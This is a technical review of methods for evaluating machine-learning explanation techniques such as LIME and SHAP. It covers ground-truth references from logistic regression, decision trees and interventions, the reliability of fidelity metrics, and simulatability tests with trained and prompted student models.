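A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With two features, x₁ and x₂, the probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

This probability does not split into one part per feature, because the same change in the sum moves it a lot near 50% and very little near 100%. Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, which are simpler:

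P / (1 − P) = e^(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Taking the logarithm leaves a plain sum:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Each feature now has its own term, its weight times its value. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues use these terms as the reference.

Suppose a lender's model is

log-odds of approval = −3 + 1 × income − 0.5 × missed payments,

with income in tens of thousands of dollars. For an applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed two payments, the log-odds are −3 + 5 − 1 = 1, which is a 73% chance of approval. The reference scores are +5 for income and −1 for missed payments.

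Many other sets of scores would add up to the same total. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues reply that the model itself uses only their decomposition to calculate the log-odds. They derive similar references for naive Bayes, which compares how likely each feature's value is in the two classes. To keep the comparison fair, they applied the explanation methods to the log-odds instead of the probability.

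*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, instead uses only the model's weights as the reference for logistic regression. In the lending example, every applicant would have the same reference scores, 1 for income and −0.5 for missed payments. Even an applicant who had never missed a payment would get −0.5 for missed payments, although that term adds nothing to their log-odds.

On the benchmark's synthetic data, the plain gradient method got a perfect 1.000 on all six measures of agreement with the weights. This method scores a feature by how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. In a logistic regression that rate is proportional to the weight, so the perfect result follows from using the weights as the reference. It confirms that the software works but is not evidence that gradients explain models better than other methods.

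### Three methods on 20 datasets

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a naive Bayes model on each of 20 tabular datasets. They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which measures how much the output changes on average when values from other records replace a feature's value. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the features in the same order as the reference, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They ranked scores by absolute value.

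The table gives average correlations for logistic regression on four of the datasets and on all 20.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.810 | 0.898 | 0.778 |
| Titanic | 0.779 | 0.245 | 0.740 |
| Donors | 0.048 | 0.346 | 0.510 |
| Insurance | 0.595 | −0.301 | 0.604 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |

On the insurance data, SHAP tended to rank the features in the opposite order to the reference. The averages for naive Bayes were slightly higher (0.552, 0.401 and 0.629), but LIME's correlation on the junk email dataset Spambase was −0.259. Even within a single dataset, a method's explanations of the same model could closely match the reference for one input and be unrelated to it for another, and none of the methods indicates when this happens.

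LPI had the highest average rank correlation for both models, but LIME came first for both on cosine similarity (based on the angle between two lists of scores) and on Euclidean distance.

Rank correlation and cosine similarity can disagree about which explanation is closer to the reference. Suppose the reference scores for three features are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Explanation A gives 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, and explanation B gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A is almost exactly right but swaps the top two features, so its rank correlation is only 0.5. B has a rank correlation of 1 because its order is right, although it greatly understates the second feature. Cosine similarity is higher for A, at 1.00, than for B, at 0.76.

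Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because users often see only a short list of features in order of importance. B would be better for a customer who receives only the main reason for a refusal, but A would be much better for an auditor who wants to know how heavily a model relies on its second feature.

### How the zero point changes the answer

The best method also depended on how the researchers scaled the data before training. The table shows the average rank correlations for logistic regression.

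| Scaling of numerical features | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (zero is the average) | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Min-max (zero is the lowest value) | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Robust (zero is the median) | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |

The choice of scaling hardly affected how well the models predicted. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may make hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. Another likely cause is that scaling changes the reference, because a feature's weight times its value measures its contribution relative to zero.

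The applicant with two missed payments shows how much this matters. Suppose the average applicant earns $55,000 and has missed 0.4 payments. If SHAP varies each feature separately, its values compare this applicant with that average:

- Income: 1 × (5 − 5.5) = −0.5.
- Missed payments: −0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = −0.8.

SHAP ranks missed payments first, while the reference ranks income first by a wide margin (5 against −1). The rank correlation is −1 even though both calculations are correct. The SHAP values explain why this applicant's log-odds are lower than average, whereas the reference shows the terms the model adds up.

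Standard scaling sets the average to zero, so the two definitions agree for numerical features. They still disagree for yes/no features, which the researchers left as 1 and 0. A "no" always has a reference score of zero, but its SHAP value is usually nonzero. The naive Bayes results fit this account. Rescaling does not change the naive Bayes reference, because the relative likelihood of a value in the two classes is the same in any units. SHAP's and LPI's average correlations for naive Bayes barely changed across the three scalings, and LIME's changed by less than 0.1.

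However, differing definitions cannot explain all the low scores. For a logistic regression, the published formula for LPI gives scores of the same size as exact SHAP values. On Banknote, where all the features are numerical and standardised, both should therefore match the reference almost perfectly. Their correlations were 0.778 and 0.898, so some of the error probably comes from approximations or how the researchers ran the methods.

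SHAP researchers have also criticised tests of this kind. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that "gradient-like tests for SHAP are ill-posed", because SHAP is not meant to measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. This applies directly to benchmarks that use weights as the reference. A low score on one of them shows that SHAP values differ from weights, which SHAP's definition already implies.

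### References from hand-made models

A researcher can also write the transparent model instead of training it. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) generates synthetic classifiers whose reasons for every decision are known by design. An evaluator can then check whether an explanation gives the right reasons, as well as whether it matches the classifier's decisions.

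If the classifier consists of rules, the reference can be the set of features in the rule that decided the case. For example, if a lender's rule approves anyone with a high income and no debt, the reference for an approved applicant contains only those two features. An F1 score can penalise an explanation for missing a feature and for adding one.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* describes how Guidotti also builds reference scores from formulas. For each input, the method finds the nearest point on the decision boundary and uses the formula's rate of change with respect to each feature there as that feature's reference score.

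Researchers sometimes use a formula only to generate data, then train another model on the data and test explanations of that model. If the trained model has learned something different from the formula, an accurate explanation of it would not match the formula. To test whether an explanation reflects the model, DFKI therefore accepts references from synthetic data only when the data allow a single rationale. Comparing an explanation with features that people have marked as important measures plausibility instead.

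*The Blame Problem* compares several references for one trained model, a logistic regression that classifies 1,000 noisy points generated with the formula 2x₀ − x₁. Reference scores from the formula are the same for every point, and so are reference scores from the model's weights. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives scores that vary from point to point. Replacing each feature with its average and recording the change in output gives the second feature no importance at most points, although both the formula and the model use it. Even though the model fits on one line, a researcher who wants to test LIME on it still has to choose among these references.

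### Decision trees as a test of the metrics

The studies described so far used transparent models to test explanation methods. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used them to test the metrics that score explanations. They call these fidelity metrics, but the metrics score feature attributions and do not compare a surrogate's outputs with a black box's. All four alter parts of an input and check whether the output responds as the attribution implies:

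- Region Perturbation removes regions in order of importance and averages the fall in the output.
- Faithfulness Estimate alters one region at a time and correlates the change in output with the region's score.
- Faithfulness Correlation does the same for several regions together, using their combined score.
- Infidelity measures the squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the actual change.

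The researchers used 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background. A formula gave each image a value based on how many of each shape it contained. They trained a decision tree on 50,000 of the images to predict this value and kept the other 2,000 for testing. The images were 128 by 128 pixels, so the tree had 16,384 features, one for each pixel.

To explain a prediction, the researchers followed the image's path through the tree, marked each pixel tested along it, and weighted those pixels by impurity. Because this explanation comes from the tree's own structure, they considered it perfect and expected every metric to give it a perfect score. They repeated the experiment with a new tree and textured backgrounds.

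| Metric | Ideal score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

None of the metrics gave the expected score. Infidelity has no upper limit, and on black backgrounds alone it ranged from 0 to 481 for individual images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

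They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to unrealistic inputs, which also affect fidelity scores for surrogates. Blacking out part of an image with a black background often leaves a picture that could have been in the dataset, but on a textured background it leaves a hole. This account is plausible, and both experiments used the same method to produce the "perfect" explanation. However, the tree changed along with the background, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the holes.

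The ideal score for Region Perturbation is also doubtful. The metric averages the fall in the model's output, in the output's own units. If a tree predicts 0.25 for an image and removing every shape reduces this to 0, even the best possible explanation cannot score more than 0.25. A low score therefore does not show that the explanation failed.

### One tree and four definitions of importance

The other low scores might also come from a difference in definitions, since a path through a tree shows which tests the tree made but not how much the output would change if a feature changed. For example, the chain-shaped lending tree from earlier rejects everyone without a high income, approves the remaining applicants who have no debt, and tests employment only for those with debt. For an applicant with a high income, no debt and long employment, the tree tests income, then debt, and approves the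 loan.

The table shows how four definitions divide the credit for this decision. The impurity and SHAP calculations assume that all eight combinations of features are equally common and that the tree was trained on the lender's two-out-of-three rule.

| Definition of importance | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests on the path | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fall in impurity at each test | 25% | 75% | 0% |
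| Change in output if the feature alone changes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP value | 73% | 13% | 13% |

Debt gets the most credit by impurity because the test on debt separates approvals from rejections completely, while the test on income leaves a mixed group. But if this applicant had debt, the tree would test employment and still approve the loan, so changing debt alone has no effect. Employment isn't on the path, yet it has a positive SHAP value because it would matter if the applicant had debt.

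Faithfulness Estimate changes one feature at a time and correlates the resulting changes with the explanation's scores. For this applicant, the correlation between the impurity scores (25%, 75% and 0%) and the actual changes (100%, 0% and 0%) would be −0.19. An explanation taken directly from the tree would therefore score below zero, even though the metric worked as designed.

The same difference may have lowered the scores in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' experiment. On a black background, for instance, many of the pixels on a tree's path are probably already black, so blacking them out changes nothing, even though the path explanation assigns them importance. The exact weights are also unclear, because the paper describes regression trees but lists Gini impurity, a classification measure, as the splitting criterion.

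Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, compared two of these definitions on models that rank documents for search queries. They derived two references from tree paths, one based on impurity and the other on how often each feature appeared. They warn that impurity scores can favour features that a tree tests only at deep levels, as happened with debt in the lending tree. For one document, the explanation method EXS had a rank correlation of 0.487 with the impurity reference but 0.296 with the frequency reference. Another method, LIRME, scored 0.400 and 0.390, so which method did better depended on the reference.

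The two references gave almost identical average results over all the test documents. With a single tree, for example, EXS had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with both. The definition may therefore matter less for comparing methods over a whole dataset than for judging one explanation. Rahnama and Bütepage also defend using paths. They argue that only the path determines a tree's prediction and that it is hard to see how a feature outside it could be important. The SHAP value for employment is a counterexample under one common definition.

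Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that count against the metrics. These studies did not use a tree, but tested metrics of this kind against general conditions for a reliable measurement. One found two metrics unreliable, and the other found that even the best of ten metrics was imperfect. So there is good reason to distrust the metrics, but the tree experiment does not show how much of the shortfall in its results comes from the metrics.

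A fairer test would use a reference explanation that follows the same definition as the metric. For a metric that alters one feature at a time, the researcher could calculate from the tree exactly how much each alteration changes the output and use those changes as the explanation. A score below 1 would then show that the metric is flawed even under its own definition.

### References from interventions on trained models

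Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that hand-written rules only suit explanation methods that need nothing but a model's outputs. A gradient method cannot run on a list of rules. They therefore test methods on trained models, including neural networks, and obtain the reference by intervention:

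reference score of a part = f(x) − f(x without that part).

Removing part of a real photograph usually leaves an unnatural image. To avoid this, the researchers built on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with separate beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a familiar input. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each outline into a time series by measuring the distance from the silhouette's centre to successive points along its edge. A third dataset was a table with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowered one feature by one step.

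They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every dataset. The table shows how much the scores from six of these methods overlapped with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
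| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

(RISE hides random parts of the input and records the effect. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one.)

The gradient method scored 0.980 for much the same reason that it scored perfectly on logistic regression. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in a feature, and the reference is the change in output for a step of 0.01. The researchers had set LIME and KernelSHAP to replace features with zero, which is usually a much larger change, so those methods measured something different from the reference.

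The ranking again depended on the similarity measure. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes, but it came first on a measure of how well a method separates important pixels from others. It scored 0.932, while the gradient method scored 0.500, about the same as a random map would. LIME had an advantage because it divides the image into segments before scoring them, which separates the bird from the empty background. According to the researchers, it still did not give the right amount of credit to each part of the bird.

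Removing one part at a time can also miss features that can substitute for each other. If an applicant has all three of the advantages in the two-out-of-three rule, removing any one of them leaves the approval unchanged. All three reference scores are then zero, although the lender would refuse an applicant with none of the advantages. SHAP would give each advantage a score of about 0.17. An intervention reference would therefore penalise SHAP's explanation in this case, even though most people would probably consider it more informative.

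### Whether success carries over to a deep network

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that good results on simple models may not carry over to complex ones. They recommend the test as an early filter, reasoning that a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to succeed on a complex one. *The Blame Problem* raises the same concern about good results, because researchers designed these methods for black boxes.

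The concern is especially serious for LIME, because its linear surrogates suit a logistic regression but may fit a neural network badly. LIME could pass a test on logistic regression and still show the large fidelity gaps between groups that Balagopalan and colleagues found when they used it to explain neural networks.

Rahnama and Bütepage's results suggest that the accuracy of explanations can fall as models become more complex. LIRME and EXS had an average rank correlation with the impurity reference of about 0.30 for a single tree of depth 4, but about 0.12 for LambdaMART, a model that combined three trees of depth 20. However, LIRME's Euclidean similarity barely declined, from 0.825 to 0.819. The experiment used one dataset, and the two models also learned in different ways, so complexity may not be the only cause.

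A deep network has no readable structure from which to derive a reference, so the final step of the comparison is usually impossible. Interventions provide a partial substitute. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti tested methods directly on a 50-layer image network, so they did not need to generalise from a readable model to a trained one. But they had to use artificial data, and they recommend such tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

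Their results also weaken the argument for using simple tests as a filter. KernelSHAP's overlap with the reference was 0.007 on time series but 0.601 on the table, which has only three features. The researchers suggest that the low time-series score arose because KernelSHAP treats every time step as a separate feature, and perhaps because they gave it few background examples. Someone who rejected KernelSHAP after the time-series result would have ruled it out for tables too. Failing a test is a good reason to reject a method only if the test uses the right definition of importance and the kind of data the method is intended for.

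Passing a test is stronger evidence that an explanation method will work on the black box when the test model poses the same difficulties. If a network probably relies on combinations of features, a rule that requires at least two of three features is a better test than a logistic regression, because each feature's effect depends on the others. If the real features are strongly correlated, the features in the test data should be too. A method that passes several such tests could still fail on the network, but there are fewer foreseeable reasons why it would.

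### The white box check

Proposals for assessing AI products now include tests on transparent models. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for assessing explanations in AI-based medical devices. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the framework is a research proposal and sets no legal requirements. Its four criteria are consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Fidelity here means how well an explanation agrees with the mechanisms behind the model's prediction.

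The framework's "White Box Check" is one of several ways to assess fidelity. The evaluator applies the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree or random forest, and compares the results with the model's known decision process. Even when a forest is too large for a person to read, a program can trace every path through it. Alternatives include deleting important features and randomising a network's parameters to see whether the explanation changes.

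The framework's own case study shows why an evaluator may need these alternatives. Lago and colleagues compared two methods that produce heatmaps for a network that detects breast lesions in synthetic X-ray images. One of them, Eigen CAM, calculates its heatmap from the network's internal feature maps, so it cannot run on a decision tree, which has no such maps. The researchers instead randomised parts of the network and masked the regions the heatmaps marked as most important.

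In the framework by Lago and colleagues, explanations must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity before medical professionals judge whether they are useful. They set no pass mark for any criterion and leave developers to justify thresholds for each application. For a white box check, developers would also need to report the transparent model, the definition of importance used for the reference and the similarity measure, since each can change which method does best.

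## Models that stand in for the human reader

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the person who reads it. To test whether an explanation is helpful without using human participants, researchers give it to a student model and check how well that model predicts the black box's outputs. Unlike a surrogate, the student model doesn't need to be interpretable.

A capable student may match 90% of the outputs without any explanation, so what counts is how much the explanation adds.

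### One student with explanations and one without

The method of Pruthi and colleagues has five steps:

1. The researcher runs the black box on a set of inputs and records its outputs.
2. An explanation method explains each output.
3. One student trains on the inputs and outputs.
4. Another student of the same design trains on the inputs, outputs and explanations.
5. Both students predict the black box's outputs on new inputs, without explanations.

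The score is

gain = A(trained with explanations) − A(trained without explanations),

where A is the share of new inputs on which the student gives the black box's answer. Neither student sees the true labels.

The explanations were highlighted words in a text, and the students learned from them in one of two ways. In attention training, a penalty pushed the student to give more weight to the highlighted words. In two-task training, the student learned to predict both the black box's output and which words were highlighted.

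The researchers first checked that good explanations help at all, using film reviews in which people had highlighted the phrases that justified their verdicts. Training a student's attention on the highlights raised its agreement with people's verdicts from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. Students did worse as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlights (a correlation of −0.72).

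They then compared seven attribution methods on a black box that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each method highlighted 10% of the words. The table shows how often two kinds of student, BERT and BiLSTM, matched the black box. BERT is a large network already trained on a lot of text, and BiLSTM is an older, smaller design.

| Highlighted words | BERT, attention training, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM, two-task training, 4,000 reviews |
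|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Black box's attention weights | 93.9% | 78.1% |

(The "code" highlights the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one.)

For the BERT student, the black box's own attention weights were the most useful explanation, and LIME was no better than no explanation. For the BiLSTM, attention weights raised agreement by 7 points, but random words raised it by 4.7, so most of the gain probably came from having a second task to train on. Random highlighting is therefore a fairer baseline than no highlighting. The benefit of random words shrank to 1.3 points with 8,000 reviews.

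The ranking of methods also depended on the student. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.52 across all pairs of student and training method and was only 0.28 for one pair. Settings such as the batch size mattered much less, with an average correlation of 0.95.

LIME ranked first on two metrics that delete words and record the change in the black box's output, but it was one of the least useful methods for students. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of altered texts, which are much like the inputs those metrics use.

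A small experiment with people did not confirm the students' ranking. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlighted words and the black box's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 20 more reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 75% for those who had seen random highlights, 69% for those who had seen highlights based on attention weights and 68% for those who had seen LIME's. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with about ten people per group, only a very large difference would have been.

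### Explanations that give the answer away

Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time because an explanation can reveal the answer. Suppose a lender highlights the first word of every application it approves and the second word of every application it refuses. A student model that sees the highlights can predict every decision without learning anything about the lender's reasons.

The coded highlights in the table work this way. A student shown them during the test would get a perfect score, but they made the BERT student worse when it was tested without them. They did help the BiLSTM student, probably because predicting the highlights gave it extra training in predicting the answer.

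An explanation could also contain all the black box's weights, which a student of the same design could copy. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only formats that people can understand and by using students with different designs.

Withholding explanations tests whether they teach something general about the black box, but it is less suitable for explanations of a single decision. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lets the student see such explanations at test time, then corrects for leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the answer. The paper studies explanations written in ordinary sentences. For example, one question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation says they are likely to be exhausted, which almost repeats the answer, "exhaustion".

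In their method, a language model trained as the student predicts the black box's answer three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the average benefit of the explanation separately for leaking and non-leaking cases:

LAS₁ = average over leaking cases of (correct with both − correct with input alone),

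LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking cases,

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

"Correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The leaking and non-leaking groups of explanations get equal weight so that the larger group does not dominate. Most explanations leak, including about 85% of human-written explanations on one dataset and about 97% on another. Hase and colleagues therefore do not treat leakage as a fault.

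Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. In those cases, the student's accuracy rises from 60% with the input alone to 90% with the explanation. In the other ten, it falls from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 26 percentage points, but the adjusted score is only (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

The adjustment is incomplete because half of the 30-point gain in the leaking group still counts, even if it comes entirely from explanations that repeat the answer. The adjustment also makes the score sensitive to a few cases. One more correct answer among the ten non-leaking cases would raise the score by 5 points. Pruthi and colleagues add that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and that it can be high if all but one do.

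### Simulated users for particular decisions

People also read explanations for reasons other than predicting a model's output. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a simulated user for a specific task. It receives the information a participant in a human study would see, such as an applicant's details and an explanation, and learns from examples to give the correct answer. The researchers train a separate one for each type of explanation and compare the simulated users' accuracy on new examples.

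Chen and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, the user predicted a black box's output. In the second, the user said whether the output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the third, the user tried to detect a fault in the training data, where some people's ages had been replaced with the average age. The human results for the first task come from Hase and Bansal (2020). For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people per task, 20 for each type of explanation.

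| Task | Explanation | Simulated user's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
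| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(Anchors gives a rule that is enough to produce the output in nearly all cases. A GAM adds up a separate function of each feature.)

The large differences between explanations that appeared with simulated users also appeared with people. LIME was far ahead with both groups on the second task, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead with both on the third. The best explanation therefore depends on the task as well as the black box.

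SHAP fails on the second task because of how it is defined. In the earlier example of a lender that penalises missed payments, an applicant who has never missed one gets a positive SHAP value for that feature, because their record is better than average. Yet more missed payments would lower their chance of approval. LIME's coefficient estimates the direction of this effect, so it gives the user the answer. This is hardly a harmful leak, since the direction is what the user wants to know.

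Leakage is a bigger concern on the first task because LIME's contributions add up to an estimate of the black box's output. A simulated user could reach 100% just by adding them.

Small differences in the simulated users' results did not carry over to people. On the second task, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the difference for people was not significant. The simulated users were also far more accurate than people. With LIME, one simulated user reached 92.9% accuracy on the second task after four training examples, whereas people averaged 69.4% after 15 practice questions. Chen and colleagues think many participants learned to use LIME's scores but others never did.

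A simulated user's accuracy thus indicates how much useful information an explanation contains, but not how much of it a person will extract. Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people. It can also improve the design of the human study. On the third task, a simulated user given SHAP explanations was 63.2% accurate with one record per question and 99.8% accurate with 100. The researchers therefore showed participants charts that summarised 1,000 records.

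Asking people which explanations they like may not identify the most helpful ones, though it would be easier. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

### Recovering the output from the top-ranked features

A stand-in reader can also be very simple. Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to recover the black box's output. For each input, AXE:

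1. takes the n features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs;
2. finds the k records in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone;
3. predicts the output that the black box gave to most of those records.

AXE fits a new nearest-neighbour model for each explanation, so it does not measure how well one global surrogate performs. Its score is the share of inputs for which the nearest-neighbour prediction matches the black box's output. AXE uses only existing records, which avoids impossible inputs.

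Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. If an explanation ranks income first, AXE looks up applicants with similar incomes, who all got the same decision, and predicts correctly. If the explanation ranks debt first, AXE looks up applicants with similar debts, some of whom were approved and some refused, and its prediction will often be wrong.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on explanations that hide discrimination. Their models based decisions on a protected feature, such as sex or race, but were built to make LIME or SHAP rank an irrelevant feature first. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that hid it (1.000 versus 0.680 for one lending model). A metric that alters the top-ranked features and measures the change in output failed in three of the ten comparisons, and one that alters the lowest-ranked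 features failed in seven. Both metrics depend on artificial inputs, as LIME and SHAP do, and the models were built to exploit this.

AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the black box uses it. In the earlier example, every applicant with long employment has no debt and everyone else has some. An explanation that names only debt would get a perfect score, although the lender also considers employment and income. AXE would also give the same score to an explanation that named the right feature but said it counted against the applicant instead of in their favour.

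### Language models that solve the task themselves

A language model can act as a student without further training. The researcher puts the examples and explanations in a prompt and asks for the black box's output on new inputs. However, the language model may already be able to do the black box's task. If a black box labels film reviews as positive or negative, a language model can label them too, and it will usually agree with any competent classifier.

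Poché and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave language models a description of a text-classification task, 20 examples with the black box's predictions, and explanations of those predictions. The models then predicted the black box's labels for 20 new texts that came without explanations. The researchers chose texts that the black box got wrong about half of the time, so a model that always gave the true label would score about 0.5.

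In one control, students received only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Matching every correct prediction contributes only 0.5 to the score, so these students must also have matched at least 40% of the black box's errors. Perhaps the same ambiguous texts misled both models.

Explanations did little to improve the language models' scores. The most useful kind, which described themes extracted from the black box's internal activations, raised scores by only about one to three points for three of the four models. Highlighted words significantly helped only one model, and written rationales did not reliably help any. Llama-3.1-8B, the least capable of the four, scored lower with every kind of explanation.

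Very different explanations could produce the same score. In one task, the student had to use short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave only words that counted against the label, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

The problem was clearest on IMDB, a set of film reviews. The students nearly always gave the true label, whatever the prompt contained, and so matched the black box only about half the time. Telling them to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when they disagreed, did not help, and it generally lowered scores across the datasets.

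Explanations helped more on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the students could rely less on their own judgement. Poché and colleagues conclude that the students' predictions came mainly from their own knowledge of the task.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the student has to learn what each one means, but an explanation can then raise the student's score just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline that did only this. Students learned that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", for example, but nothing about how the black box recognised surgeons. With hidden class names, this baseline scored highest, 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation. It was no better than no explanation when the names were visible.

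These results come from models with at most 15 billion parameters, used without step-by-step reasoning. More capable models may make better use of explanations, but they are also better at solving the task directly. Kenny and colleagues got more encouraging results with a different design, based on human studies.

### When trained and prompted students disagree

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a prompted student with a trained one on the same explanations. The black boxes were three language models that answered questions about short passages. Each of the 1,204 test cases had two questions about one passage. The student had to predict the black box's answer to one question, and the explanations were about its answer to the other.

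The prompted student was GPT-5-mini, which saw the explanation while making its prediction. The trained student was a smaller language model that learned from the black box's answers, with or without explanations, and then made its predictions without seeing any explanations. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exact matches when the black box was Llama-3-8B.

| Explanation | Gain for prompted student (points) | Gain for trained student (points) |
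|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 15.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fluent rewording of the important text | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first for both students, but explanations that gave the most important sentence ranked second for the prompted student and last, by a tiny margin, for the trained one. The rank correlation between the two students is only about 0.1, compared with about 0.4 for another black box, Mistral-7B.

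Hong and Roth calculate a different correlation, checking for each type of explanation whether the black boxes with larger gains for the prompted student also had larger gains for the trained one. They report the strongest positive correlation for step-by-step reasoning, and weaker or negative ones for explanations built from important sentences and words. The correlations computed from the published gains are −0.31 for the sentence, −0.12 for the sentence and word together, and 0.64 for the word alone. Each uses six values (two measures for each of three black boxes), so all three are very uncertain.

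The trained student's ranking is also uncertain. One point is about 12 questions, and four of the six explanations in the table moved its score in the same direction by one point or less. The clearest finding is that most explanations that helped the prompted student had almost no effect on the trained one.

This may be because the explanations gave the prompted student facts that it lacked. The prompts printed in the paper contain the questions and the black box's earlier answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence would supply part of the missing text. The trained student had the passage during the test and did not need the quoted sentence. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the prompted student's score by 4.5 points, although the sentence selected by the attribution method raised it by 16.9.

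The black box's reasoning could also give away its answer. In one case, the student had to predict how the black box would answer a question about when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, the student predicted 1890. The reasoning included a statement that the passage did not mention such an office, and after seeing it, the student correctly predicted that the black box would label the question unanswerable.

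Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers, to test how much information the reasoning contained about a particular black box. Llama's reasoning raised the score by 24.0 points for predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for predicting those of the other two models. Mistral's reasoning was more useful for predicting the other two models than for predicting Mistral. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the black box.

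The choice of prompted student also matters. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from the most important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Step-by-step reasoning remained clearly the best, at 17.9 points.

### Controls and what they fix

Poché and colleagues make several recommendations for tests that use language models as readers:

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
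|---|---|
| Include a large share of the black box's errors | A student can score well by giving the true answer |
| Use new or difficult tasks | A student can rely on what it already knows |
| Add a baseline that only reveals the labels | A high score may reward leakage |
| Use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report each separately | A result may apply to only one student |
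| Repeat the test many times and report the size of each effect as well as its significance | A difference may be due to chance, or too small to matter |

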